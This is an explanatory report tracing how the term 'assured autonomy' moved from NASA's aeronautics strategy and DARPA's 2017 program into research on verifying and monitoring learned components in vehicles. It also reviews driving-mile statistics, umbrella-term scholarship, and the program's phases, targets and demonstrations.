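# How the name "assured autonomy" spread from DARPA into academic research

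## What does assured autonomy mean, and what would make it a field?

Assured autonomy is the goal of giving people confidence, justified by evidence, that a machine will behave safely and correctly in a stated setting with little or no human supervision. The machine may be a car, a drone, a ship or a medical device. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the U.S. military, opened a program called Assured Autonomy. Workshops, a community roadmap, university centers and a conference have since used the name, though their organizers do not all mean the same thing by it.

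### The vocabulary

DARPA's public program page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines autonomy as the ability to reach goals alone, or with very little human supervision, in complex, hard-to-predict surroundings. A factory robot that repeats one weld behind a fence works unsupervised, but it doesn't fit this definition because its builders planned for nearly everything that happens there.

Assurance is an older term from safety engineering. Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, defined it as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence" in *Assured Autonomy* (2017), the slides that introduced the program to potential applicants. Anyone can make a declaration, so the word needs a stricter meaning: confidence justified by evidence.

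Engineers usually present that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links it to claims about a system's safety. For electronic brakes, the top claim might be that the car slows whenever the driver presses the pedal. Narrower claims support it, such as that the pedal sensor reads correctly and that one broken wire does not disable the brakes. Test results or analyses support each of these narrower claims, and a skeptical reviewer can challenge any step in the argument.

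Brakes of this kind are a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes, so a software failure can cause a collision that restarting the software does not undo. DARPA uses the term "learning-enabled component" for a part whose behavior comes from a learning process rather than hand-written rules, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. DARPA deliberately made the definition broad enough to also include controllers that learn by trial and error and software that learns how the vehicle itself moves.

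Neema compared two braking systems to show where the difficulty starts. In the first, electronics carry the driver's command to the brakes, and engineers can assure its safety. The second brakes by itself to avoid a collision. It adds a camera, a neural network trained to interpret the images, and a controller that adapts as it runs. Neema told the applicants that engineers could not assure the safety of the second system.

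### Why the old checks fall short

Traditional certification relies on a disciplined design process followed by tests of the finished system. DARPA complained that the standards behind it mostly assume a human operator in the loop, and also assume that the machine stops changing once it enters service. A component that keeps learning violates the second assumption. But even a network that its makers freeze before delivery causes problems, as an example from the notes of a 2019 workshop shows.

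Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers measure code coverage, meaning how much of a program their tests have exercised. This makes sense for hand-written software. The program that lowers an aircraft's landing gear, for example, has a branch that refuses to do so above a certain airspeed, and unless a test reaches that branch, nobody has checked how it behaves. A typical neural network has hardly any branches. Its code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, and how well it works depends on the numbers it multiplies by. One photograph is enough to run essentially all the code, even if those numbers are random. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues point out in *Panel Summaries and Notes* that a single test case can thus satisfy the coverage metric while revealing almost nothing about whether the network classifies inputs correctly.

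The tester can try more photographs, but it is hard to know when to stop. Humphrey and colleagues note that the dangerous cases are rare and hard to find, and that developers cannot easily tell whether their training data cover everything the machine will encounter. Developers also cannot check the network against a written specification of a pedestrian, because nobody knows how to write one in terms of pixels, which is largely why they trained a network instead.

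Stronger methods exist for conventional systems. Engineers can build a mathematical model of the machine and use verification, which means showing by proof or exhaustive analysis that the system satisfies a precisely stated property. Neema described this approach as rigorous, limited only by the accuracy of the models and the coverage of the tests, but only for systems that do not learn and that work in well-understood environments. Outside those limits, the evidence holds only while stated assumptions remain true, such as the assumption that camera images resemble the ones used in training. Engineers call a departure from the training data "distribution shift", and morning fog can be enough to cause it.

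DARPA proposed continual assurance as a remedy. Engineers would make a provisional argument for the machine's safety at design time, then monitor the machine in operation and re-evaluate the argument as the machine and its surroundings changed.

### Why nobody can simply drive the miles

A simpler alternative is to put the machine on the road and count the accidents. Neema dismissed this approach at the start of the briefing, citing figures of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The slide credits all three to a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, but they are not equally well supported.

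Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* starts from the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet of driverless cars had the same rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ, where F is the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of no deaths falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without killing anyone would have shown, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

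Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and a regulator may want to know that they are better than people, not merely as good. Here the numbers grow quickly. Kalra and Paddock supposed that the cars' true fatality rate was 20% below the human one, and asked how many miles would give an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence. Their formula is

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile, λ₁ is the cars' rate, and the two numbers on top come from the chosen confidence and detection chance. The answer is 11.3 billion miles. Because the gap between the rates sits squared in the denominator, small improvements are ruinously expensive to prove: for cars only 5% safer, the total rises to 215 billion.

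The figure of 11 billion miles is sound for the question it answers. The 500-year figure also assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Ten thousand cars would need about five years. The $6 billion figure is not in the RAND report. It works out at roughly 55 cents a mile, which looks like an ordinary cost of running a car, but Neema's slide doesn't show how it was derived.

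Fleets have grown a great deal. By September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). That is about 2% of 11 billion miles, but it is well past the 161 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a 20% improvement in injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Showing that a car is much safer than a human driver also takes far fewer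 miles than showing that it is 20% safer.

This is good evidence about robotaxis, and citing the 500-year figure without accounting for what has happened since 2016 is out of date. But Waymo gathered the evidence by putting the cars on public roads. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that nobody had a proven, practical way to determine safety before widespread use. Kalra added that waiting for perfect proof also does harm, because human drivers keep crashing in the meantime. The problem is harder for DARPA. An unmanned naval vessel can't accumulate miles in a commercial taxi service, and if its software keeps learning, the miles it covered last year only partly reflect how it behaves now.

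### How a DARPA program works

The engineering problem would exist under any name, but the way DARPA funds research may help explain why the name "assured autonomy" spread. The agency has no research laboratories of its own. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, first published in 2010) describes a staff of little more than a hundred with about $3 billion to spend. Much of the initiative lies with program managers, technical people who typically come from universities or industry for a limited time. A manager chooses a theme, publishes a call for proposals and selects "performers", which are the companies, universities and laboratories that DARPA pays to do the work. The program then runs for a fixed term. Neema planned 48 months for Assured Autonomy, in three phases, with several technical areas whose performers would have to work together. Applicants who proposed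 only a piece of the research could expect to join a larger team.

Fuchs interviewed some fifty people about how managers use this position. In one example from the 1990s, a university researcher brought a manager a graph with two data points on the electrical behavior of silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. It arrived by fax the next day, and the researcher got a small grant. The manager then telephoned IBM, learned that a scientist there was pursuing the same idea, and funded that work too, with about $2 million. DARPA required the people it funded to present their results to one another at workshops, so scientists who had never published together heard about each other's work.

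The money also worked as a signal. One professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation, a civilian U.S. agency that funds basic research, tends to fund an idea after DARPA has made it respectable. Program managers insisted that a technology should not depend on DARPA to keep going.

Fuchs studied semiconductor research in one DARPA office between 1992 and 2008, while Assured Autonomy came from a different office a decade later, and the study is about networks of researchers, not what anyone called them. Still, a program's title might give the researchers in such a network a common label. A specialist in mathematical proof, a control engineer and a machine-learning researcher may have no journal or conference in common, but for four years they work under the same contract heading. It appears on their proposals, their slides and the acknowledgments of their papers, and any of them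 who wants further funding afterwards can use the phrase when approaching the next sponsor.

### Umbrella terms

Science policy scholars Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, call such phrases umbrella terms, meaning broad names that funders and researchers with different aims can share. Researchers need money for the work they want to do, and officials need a public problem to justify spending the money they have. A phrase that sounds like science to researchers and like a solution to officials helps them reach an agreement.

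Their main example is nanotechnology. The word was in use through the 1980s and 1990s, but many scientists who worked at that scale were content to call their subject materials science or chemistry. Then in 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other countries rushed to match the spending, and institutes changed their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, 142 of which were still appearing. The physicists who won the 1986 Nobel Prize for the scanning tunneling microscope had placed their work in surface science, but people later counted it as a milestone of nanotechnology. Eric Drexler had promoted the word for years with a vision of building things molecule by molecule, which the mainstream now dismissed as science fiction.

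The same scholars contrast this with research on sustainability, where "sustainability science," "global change research" and "earth system science" competed and no single name had become standard by the time they wrote. They also describe a gray zone in sustainability research between new work and old work that scientists relabeled purely to qualify for funding, which outsiders can find hard to tell apart.

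Such names are not necessarily empty. Bernadette Bensaude Vincent's *The politics of buzzwords at the interface of technoscience, market and society* (2014) examines stock phrases that policy makers and companies use freely, such as "responsible innovation" and "personalised medicine." According to fpol.no's reading of the article, buzzwords help shape the technological landscape, even though people often dismiss them as hollow or misleading. Rip and Voß agree that a name has effects once money and organizations depend on it. They also warn that studying an umbrella term strengthens it, even when the study sets out to deconstruct it.

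### Five tests for a field

None of these scholars offers a checklist for when a budget heading has become the name of a field. The five tests below are this report's own, drawn from what those scholars describe.

1. **A shared definition.** People who use the name agree, at least roughly, on what it covers and what falls outside it. Quarrels over the boundary are normal in a young field. Indifference to the boundary is a worse sign.
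2. **Meetings that outlast the first sponsor.** DARPA obliges its performers to meet, so a workshop held during a program is evidence of a contract. A series that continues for years after the program ends is evidence of something more.
3. **Researchers who identify with the name.** They use it for their laboratories, their papers and themselves, including when no grant requires it.
4. **Money from unrelated sources.** If DARPA's backing makes an idea respectable to other funders, a second agency may simply be following the first. Support counts for more when it comes from a sponsor with a need of its own.
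5. **Teaching or standards that carry the name.** Rip and Voß list education and training among the signs that a field has settled into institutions. For an engineering subject it makes sense to add technical standards, which bind people who never took the original sponsor's money.

A name does not have to pass all five. Nanotechnology attracted plenty of funding and journals, and its practitioners became "nanoscientists," but its definition stayed loose enough that the European Commission began writing "nanotechnologies" in the plural. Sustainability science got its own journal in 2006 and a section in the proceedings of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences in 2008, while its rivals continued under other names.

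The tests also measure the success of the name, which can differ from the success of the research. A method for checking a neural network will catch the same errors whatever its inventors call their field. Rip and Voß expect that an umbrella term may disappear but leave behind lasting organizations and working relationships.

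## Who used the phrase before DARPA?

NASA used the phrase "assured autonomy" before DARPA did. By August 2017, NASA's aeronautics directorate, which studies aircraft and air traffic, had been using it as the name of a research area for four years. NASA meant something broader by it, though, and it is harder to establish whether DARPA took the phrase from NASA.

### NASA's sixth thrust

NASA used the phrase "assured autonomy" in August 2013, when its administrator, Charles Bolden, unveiled a new strategy for aeronautics research (*NASA announces new strategic vision for aeronautics research*, 2013). NASA chose six research "thrusts" in response to growing demand for air travel, climate and energy issues, and technologies arriving from outside aviation. Most had fairly concrete aims, such as gathering data for a noise standard that might let supersonic aircraft fly over land. The sixth was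 "Assured autonomy for aviation transformation." NASA said only that it would enable more automation and autonomy across the aviation system, and did not define "assured."

The name may be a little older. Jaiwon Shin, who headed the directorate, listed the same thrust in *NASA Aeronautics Research*, an undated set of slides that includes aircraft orders through August 2012. Shin called another thrust "Ultra-Efficient Commercial Transports," but the 2013 announcement has "vehicles" instead of "Transports," so the list in the slides could be an earlier draft. One slide also has the heading "Assured Autonomy for Safety Critical Systems," which is closer to what DARPA later meant.

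NASA officials repeated the phrase to several audiences over the next year. Shin's talk at Virginia Tech in April 2014 covered the six thrusts, according to Virginia Tech's *NASA Aeronautics Strategic Vision*. Edgar Waggoner presented the thrust to Congress as part of the research portfolio for fiscal 2015. In a briefing to an advisory committee of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA summarized the thrust as "Develop high impact aviation autonomy applications," a goal that does not include assurance.

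NASA named its sixth strategic thrust before it had worked out much of the content. It based the thrust's research agenda largely on the recommendations of a 2014 study of autonomy in civil aviation by the National Research Council, which advises the U.S. government on science. The council's own term was "increasingly autonomous" systems. NASA published the first full edition of its strategic plan in 2015 and had a detailed roadmap for the sixth thrust a year later.

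### The 2016 roadmap

Mark Ballin of NASA presented the roadmap to a roundtable of aviation experts on August 2, 2016. In the slides, *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (2016), he distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows a script, which may be sophisticated, and stops to wait for human help when something unplanned happens. An autonomous system decides for itself what to do, though someone else sets its goals.

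The long-term vision was that anyone could fly safely anywhere at any time, in a sky with 1,000 times more vehicles than in 2016. Ballin argued that people could not manage an aviation system of that size and complexity without machine intelligence. The plan therefore required autonomy, and NASA would have to find a way to make it safe.

The roadmap divided the work into 30 research challenges under five themes. Only five of the challenges came under "Assurance, Verification, and Validation." The others concerned designing intelligent machines, teaming them with people, putting them into service and testing them. But the assurance challenges were close to what DARPA would soon fund. Ballin proposed research on runtime assurance methods to detect and avert unsafe results, on how to tell when an intelligent system is reliable enough for a safety-critical job, and on keeping an adaptive system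 certified throughout its working life. One of the design challenges was to keep a machine's behavior predictable as it learns.

Elsewhere in the presentation, Ballin described 17 candidate products that NASA had drawn up for 2025. One was a small prototype aircraft that would "refuse to crash" in selected emergencies. Another was a drone that could recognize that it had lost control during several simulated faults at once, then deliberately crash where it would not harm people or property. Others included robotic airport tugs and a fully autonomous transport aircraft to show what the technology could do and what it would cost. Product 15, the one most directly about assurance, was a first set of certification standards for runtime assurance and "continuous certification," which NASA hoped to obtain by brokering agreement between regulators and industry.

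NASA collected 46 responses from the aviation community, and Ballin reported that they were largely positive or neutral. One critic objected that the roadmap treated networks of collaborating machines as the final stage without showing why, when the rest of the industry seemed to be moving in a different direction. Another, writing a year before DARPA adopted the name, said the scope was "so broad now that it can support nearly any form of autonomy research," which is a fair description of an umbrella term. The same critic added that NASA risked doing a lot of good work that never added up to a solution.

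At the same roundtable, NASA (2016) announced that it would plan a new Autonomous Systems Project during fiscal 2017 to carry out the roadmap. The planning team first had to give "sharp answers" on why NASA was doing autonomy research at all and whether the research was disruptive enough. NASA had named the thrust three years earlier.

### What "assured" meant at NASA

NASA used the phrase as the title of the whole thrust, which included projects that had little to do with proving anything safe. It also used the phrase more narrowly, for the last of three stages in the timetable.

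The first stage in NASA's *Strategic Implementation Plan 2017 Update* (2017) was "bounded" autonomy, in which a machine handles single functions. NASA proposed to assure these functions by limiting where and how they applied. For example, a drone might be allowed to choose its own route, but only over one empty field. The second stage was "flexible" autonomy, in which machines carry out whole missions and receive more authority as they earn trust. In the third stage, large networks of machines with "assured autonomy" would pursue policy-level goals, and society would have high confidence in them.

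NASA expected technical evidence, and it warned in the same plan that the difficulty of verification would affect the pace of progress. But "assured" in the timetable also described a level of public acceptance that would follow from decades of experience, which is quite different from confidence backed by evidence about one machine in a stated setting. A drone confined to its field might have excellent evidence to support it and still be two stages short of assured autonomy in NASA's sense.

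### From 2017 to the present

NASA has changed the dates more than the wording. In its *Strategic Implementation Plan 2019 Update* (2019) it added a short vision for the thrust, to "safely implement autonomy in aviation applications," and defined autonomy as self-governance without external control. The three stages stayed the same. In the next edition, NASA (2023) kept the stages but moved all of them back:

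| Stage | Goals the machines can carry out | 2017 and 2019 plans | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | Single functions | 2015–2025 | 2020–2035 |
| Flexible autonomy | Whole missions | 2025–2035 | 2035–2045 |
| Assured autonomy | Policy-level goals | After 2035 | After 2045 |

NASA's 2023 plan put the start of assured autonomy ten years later than its 2017 plan had. The 2023 plan was also more specific about where to begin, naming aircraft that watch and fight wildfires around the clock. It added the condition that autonomy in traditional aviation had to show an unequivocal improvement in overall safety.

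The thrust's status in 2026 is unclear. In March 2025, NASA's *Strategic Implementation Plan* web page still listed it and gave the 2023 edition of the plan as the latest. That July, the directorate's head, Robert Pearce, presented a new vision with four focus areas in *NASA Aeronautics Future Vision* (2025). The area closest to the thrust is "Automate airspace and safety management capabilities." The presentation does not use the phrase "assured autonomy," and none of the directorate's ten projects for fiscal 2026 has "autonomy" in its name. Pearce showed the same areas and projects in September in *NASA Aeronautics* (2025).

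Money was part of the reason for the new vision. The White House had proposed $589 million for NASA aeronautics in fiscal 2026, down from $935 million, according to Aerospace America (2025). The magazine also reported that the new focus areas replaced four older ones. NASA had used focus areas alongside the thrusts before, so the new list doesn't prove that it abolished the sixth thrust. No NASA document from 2026 has turned up that keeps or withdraws that thrust, but by late 2025 the directorate's head was describing its research without the phrase.

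### The Pentagon's version of the problem

Military researchers had come to much the same problem through testing. Ballin's team drew on seven reference documents, including a 2012 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Another was a survey of how the armed services and other federal agencies viewed autonomy. So NASA was already using ideas from defense in its plans before DARPA used the phrase.

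In 2015 a Pentagon working group set out a strategy for testing autonomous systems, with five research goals:

1. Better methods and tools for writing and analyzing requirements.
2. Design and construction that produce evidence along the way.
3. Evidence that accumulates from early research through development to operational tests.
4. Ways to predict a system's behavior while it runs, and to recover when it goes wrong.
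5. Assurance arguments for autonomous systems.

The wording of the fifth goal is close to DARPA's later title. More importantly, the list has most of the ingredients of continual assurance: evidence gathered at design time, monitoring of the machine in operation, and a structured argument connecting the two. The Defense Science Board returned to autonomy in 2016 with a study that focused heavily on trust and called for new ways to test software that learns and adapts. A DARPA manager looking for a theme could take this as an official statement of need from inside the Defense Department.

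### Other uses before August 2017

The other early uses that are easy to document also come from NASA. In January 2014, Christine Belcastro of NASA's Langley Research Center contributed a paper called *Safety-Assured Autonomy Technologies for Future Air Transportation* to a National Science Foundation workshop on cyber-physical systems in transportation. This exposed researchers who worked on cars and trains, as well as aircraft, to a close variant of the phrase. There are probably other examples, since both words are common in engineering.

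A better-documented use of the phrase comes from a two-day meeting that NASA researchers held in San Diego in January 2016, where one of the four sessions was titled "Managing Key Issues for Assured Autonomy." *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) describes the meeting. The participants included people from the Air Force and Navy research laboratories, the FAA, Lockheed Martin, Honeywell and several universities.

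Their main conclusion was that engineers should verify what an autonomous system must not do, because nobody can predict everything it will do. Tom Apker of the Naval Research Laboratory described a monitor that puts a "safety cage" around the autonomous software and triggers protective measures when the system is about to leave it. Steven Young of NASA described a small box that attaches to a drone and warns when the drone gets too close to its limits. Others suggested that regulators should license autonomous systems by testing their proficiency, as they do with human drivers. Yu Gu, a roboticist from West Virginia University, questioned whether anyone should attempt assured autonomy in unstructured environments. Gu had watched other teams' robots at a competition and could not work out what they were doing.

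Brat and colleagues also listed the need for new ways to verify learning and adaptive systems among the key findings, since certification standards did not deal adequately with a system's ability to learn. But few officials seem to have been worried. John Valasek of Texas A&M University, whose drones had passed a series of Air Force safety reviews, told the meeting that the reviewers were not thinking about learning and adaptation. Eric Johnson of Georgia Tech had flown an adaptive controller in a competition whose regulators knew about it and gave it no extra scrutiny. Valasek attributed the lack of concern to the fact that a human could always take over manually.

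### What DARPA could have inherited

Others had used the phrase and identified the problem before DARPA did. By the end of 2016, NASA and the Pentagon had between them called for runtime monitoring, certification that continues throughout a machine's life, and structured assurance arguments. DARPA's idea of continual assurance combined and sharpened these proposals.

No document found so far shows that Neema or anyone else at DARPA knew of NASA's usage. This is weak evidence that DARPA chose the name independently, because agencies do not cite sources for the names of their programs. The phrase had been public since 2013, and military researchers had attended a NASA workshop with a session named after it. But the name is natural enough that the two agencies could have chosen it separately.

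DARPA's own contribution was to make learned components, the ones engineers least knew how to assure, the main subject of a program. In the 2017 plan, published a few months before DARPA's announcement, NASA had promised special attention to whether machine-learning functions could adapt to new conditions. But this was one concern among many in a plan that also covered supersonic aircraft and alternative fuels.

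DARPA's title also left off NASA's words "for aviation transformation," so researchers could use it in proposals about cars, ships or medical devices as well as aircraft.

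## What did DARPA's program set out to do, and what did it deliver?

DARPA wanted tools that would let engineers argue for the safety of a machine with learned components, and keep checking that argument while the machine was in use. By January 2020 the teams it funded had tried early versions on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle, and they later put about 25 tools on a public website. It is harder to tell whether they reached the numerical targets Neema suggested in 2017, because DARPA's account of the first phase contains no comparable figures.

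### An offshoot of another program

The research began inside a different program, Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which was about learning systems that can give people reasons for their conclusions. The May 2017 edition of DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology*, a part of the agency's budget request, does not list Assured Autonomy in the group of programs that later included it. The closest match is one sentence in the plans for Explainable Artificial Intelligence, about "predictable and trustable autonomous operations in uncertain and adversarial environments."

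The next edition of DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology*, from February 2018, gave Assured Autonomy its own budget line and called it "an outgrowth from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program." DARPA now planned to spend $14.7 million on it in fiscal 2018 and had cut that year's plan for Explainable Artificial Intelligence from $23.8 million to $18.4 million. The total for the group stayed at $82.1 million, so DARPA seems to have funded the new program by cutting others in the group. The budgets suggest that the research idea developed inside DARPA, but they don't show where the title came from.

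Neema briefed applicants on August 15, 2017. DARPA announced the program the next day and posted Neema's call for proposals on August 18, with an October deadline. In the announcement, Neema preferred to start from explicit safety goals and ask for evidence that the machine meets them, rather than rely on standards that prescribe a design process (DARPA, 2017). This suits a machine that learns, because the goals can stay fixed while the machine changes.

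The program was much narrower than its title suggests. In December 2017 Neema told C4ISRNET, a defense technology publication, that the tools should provide a measurable level of assurance "especially around navigation and collision avoidance." The tools would deal with where and how a vehicle moves, not with combat decisions. Neema wanted a vehicle to predict what turning the wheel by three degrees would do three seconds later, and to compare many such actions at once. He warned that comprehensive proofs for these algorithms were "really hard."

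DARPA softened the wording of its goal early on. At the August briefing, Neema proposed to guarantee safety in "adversarial" environments. By February 2018 the agency was writing "uncertain" instead, which is an easier standard to meet because it can cover conditions such as fog without covering deliberate attempts to fool a camera.

### Four technical areas

Neema divided the work into four technical areas and illustrated them with an imaginary autonomous ship. The ship had to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and later to trail a vessel that was trying to get away.

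The first area, "design for assurance," covered tools that engineers use before a machine enters service. Some would prove properties mathematically, using methods explained in the next section, and others would run simulations. DARPA had said in its announcement that simulation gives very little confidence about rare disasters, so Neema asked for simulators that drive a system toward behavior its designers had not expected. He also wanted ways to assemble components without losing properties that engineers had already established, and tools to generate runtime monitors automatically from the design.

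Those monitors belonged to the second area, "assurance monitoring and control." Performers would write software to run on the machine itself, including monitors that enforce hard safety limits and others that detect distribution shift and estimate how well a learned component is handling it. They would also develop "safety-aware learning," algorithms that stay within safety limits even while they learn. This matters for a ship that learns by trial and error, because it should avoid collisions during learning too.

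Neema called the third area "dynamic assurance." Performers would give the assurance case a precise mathematical meaning, so that a computer could re-evaluate it while the machine was running and estimate how far the case could still be trusted. They would also look for ways to generate parts of the case automatically from descriptions of the design.

In the fourth area, performers supplied the vehicles, simulators and "challenge problems" that the other teams would use to test their tools. Neema barred companies chosen for this work from also receiving money under the other three areas, so that no company would set the tests for its own tools. The platforms had to be unclassified. He expected to fund two and asked the research teams to plan for both, to show that the tools did not depend on one kind of vehicle.

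### How the evidence fits together

What connected the areas was conditional evidence, which holds only while stated assumptions remain true. Suppose engineers can prove that a ship will stay 500 meters from other vessels, provided that its neural network recognizes those vessels correctly. The proof is of little use alone, since nobody can promise in advance that the network will always be right. Neema's plan was to keep the proof and have the ship check the assumption as it sailed:

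1. The platform performers describe the ship and set the problem, such as crossing a busy channel.
2. The design performers produce the proof, together with a list of the assumptions it relies on.
3. The monitoring performers write software that watches for signs that an assumption has failed, such as camera images that no longer resemble the training images.
4. The dynamic assurance performers connect the proof and the monitor to the ship's assurance case. When the monitor raises an alarm, the computer lowers its confidence in every safety claim that depends on the proof.
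5. The assurance case and the monitors go back to the platform performers, who install them on the ship and test whether the whole arrangement works.

Before this, specialists in proof, runtime monitoring and assurance cases could each do useful work alone. But a proof applies only to a model of the machine, and the machine may behave differently. An engineer with only a monitor can learn that something has changed without knowing which safety claims the change undermines. An assurance case goes out of date when the machine or its surroundings change. In Neema's scheme, each specialist's output became an input for another.

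He wrote this dependence into the terms of the program. The design performers had to supply evidence that the dynamic assurance performers could use. The dynamic assurance performers would guide the other two groups and lead the effort to combine their results. As the previous section described, NASA and the Pentagon had already asked for most of these elements. DARPA paid people to make them work together on the same vehicle, which is good reason to think the name stood for a real research problem as well as a budget heading.

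### The numerical targets

Neema gave applicants a table of targets for each phase of the program:

| What the performers would improve | Neema's 2017 baseline | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system they could verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
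| Extra computing load from monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in an assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

He labeled the table "illustration purposes" and told applicants to propose their own measures to match the objectives. The figures therefore show how much DARPA hoped to achieve, and a team that missed one had not necessarily failed to meet a commitment.

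A dimension is one quantity in the mathematical description of the system. A rigid aircraft needs 12, three each for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. If engineers divided each dimension into ten steps and checked every combination, going from 20 dimensions to 100 would raise the number of cases from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. Practical methods avoid checking every combination, but they still become harder to use as dimensions are added. Neema's count presumably leaves out camera pixels, because even a small image has thousands.

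The monitoring target reflects the limited computing power on board many vehicles. If a drone's processor is already busy steering, it may not be able to run monitors that add 50% to its workload. The target for trials implies that 10 to 100 physical tests would eventually be enough. Neema did not define a trial, so readers cannot compare this figure with the 11 billion miles he had cited a few slides earlier.

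### Schedule and money

Neema planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, running from May 2018 to April 2022, each ending with a demonstration. The first two demonstrations for the imaginary ship would take place in simulation, and the last would involve a physical vessel or a stand-in for one.

The first phase seems to have run close to plan. An 18-month phase starting in May 2018 would have ended around the end of October 2019, and DARPA wrote on January 29, 2020 that the phase had "recently concluded" after 18 months. But the budget plans slipped. In February 2018, DARPA intended to produce the challenge problems in fiscal 2018 and apply the technology to several platforms in fiscal 2019. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) listed both tasks a year later than first planned. The earlier plan was probably too optimistic, since Neema's schedule had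 the performers starting only five months before fiscal 2018 ended.

In the same 2019 document, DARPA put the program's funding at $15.7 million for fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million for fiscal 2019, and asked for $25.6 million for fiscal 2020. It attributed the increase to faster development and to testing of the technology on several platforms. The three years total about $58.8 million, assuming the 2020 request was fully funded. The program was due to run for more than a year and a half after fiscal 2020, so its total cost was probably higher.

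These were ordinary sums for the agency. The Explainable Artificial Intelligence program received slightly more in each of the same years, and Assured Autonomy made up about 16% of the 2020 request for its group of programs. DARPA did not break the money down by recipient, so the budget does not show how much reached universities.

### The first demonstrations

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes what the performers achieved in the first phase. The platforms were an aircraft from Boeing, a military vehicle called the Polaris MRZR from the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, and an undersea vehicle from Northrop Grumman.

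| Platform | Who supplied it | Who developed the assurance tools | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft and flight simulator | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT Inc. | Taxi along a centerline and avoid obstacles |
| Polaris MRZR | U.S. Army | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect equipment on the seafloor without a map |

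On the airfield, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the testers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. The Berkeley researchers also built VerifAI, a toolkit for designing and analyzing systems that contain learned components.

Collins Aerospace worked on the same problem with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, this team simulated a defect in a learned component of Boeing's taxiing system and showed a monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe. This directly tested the second technical area, but the team chose the defect, and an unforeseen fault might have been harder to catch.

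HRL Laboratories came closest to the chain of evidence that Neema had sketched. Its researchers used mathematical models of the learned components, with computer-checked proofs of safety, and added a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from the model. They also computed when a neural network would be unsafe, then simulated those scenarios to confirm that the predicted failures occurred. On the vehicle itself, their verified software separated laser measurements of the ground from all others so the vehicle could detect obstacles in its path.

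The undersea results concern usefulness more than safety. The vehicle could find its way with only basic guidance, where operators would previously have written detailed instructions. DARPA said the mission took significantly less time and energy, and that the vehicle combined what would typically have been several missions into one. The Vanderbilt researchers built ALC, a set of tools for designing, training and verifying a learned component in one place.

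Two teams had put their software on real vehicles in the first phase, earlier than Neema's schedule for the imaginary ship required. But DARPA presented these examples as the program's best and did not say how many tests the teams ran, or how often the monitors missed a hazard or stopped a vehicle for no reason. It also did not mention assurance cases, although one of the program's technical areas was about them. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase would focus on larger systems, covering more hazards and coping with changes in the surroundings.

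### Did the performers reach the targets?

In its 2020 account, DARPA did not report that the performers had met any of the four targets. It did not say how many dimensions the verified systems had, how much computing power the monitors used, how many items of conditional evidence there were, or how many physical trials the tools had saved. It claimed "significant performance improvements over a baseline system" for the HRL software, but gave no number, and improved performance was not one of the targets.

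The larger targets were set for the second and third phases. Under Neema's schedule, the demonstrations for those phases would have taken place around January 2021 and April 2022, so an account from January 2020 could not show whether the teams met those targets. The teams may have published relevant results in their own papers, using the measures they proposed to DARPA. Without those figures, there is no basis for saying whether they met the targets.

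### The public tools

The program's most visible product is a website. According to Neema's program page, the research would produce publicly available tools for commercial and military use, built into the software engineers use to design their machines. By August 2021, the website was a working portal with documentation, video demonstrations and examples (Barve, 2021). Visitors who obtain access can run some of the tools in a web browser without installing them, and the site lists publications by the teams DARPA funded.

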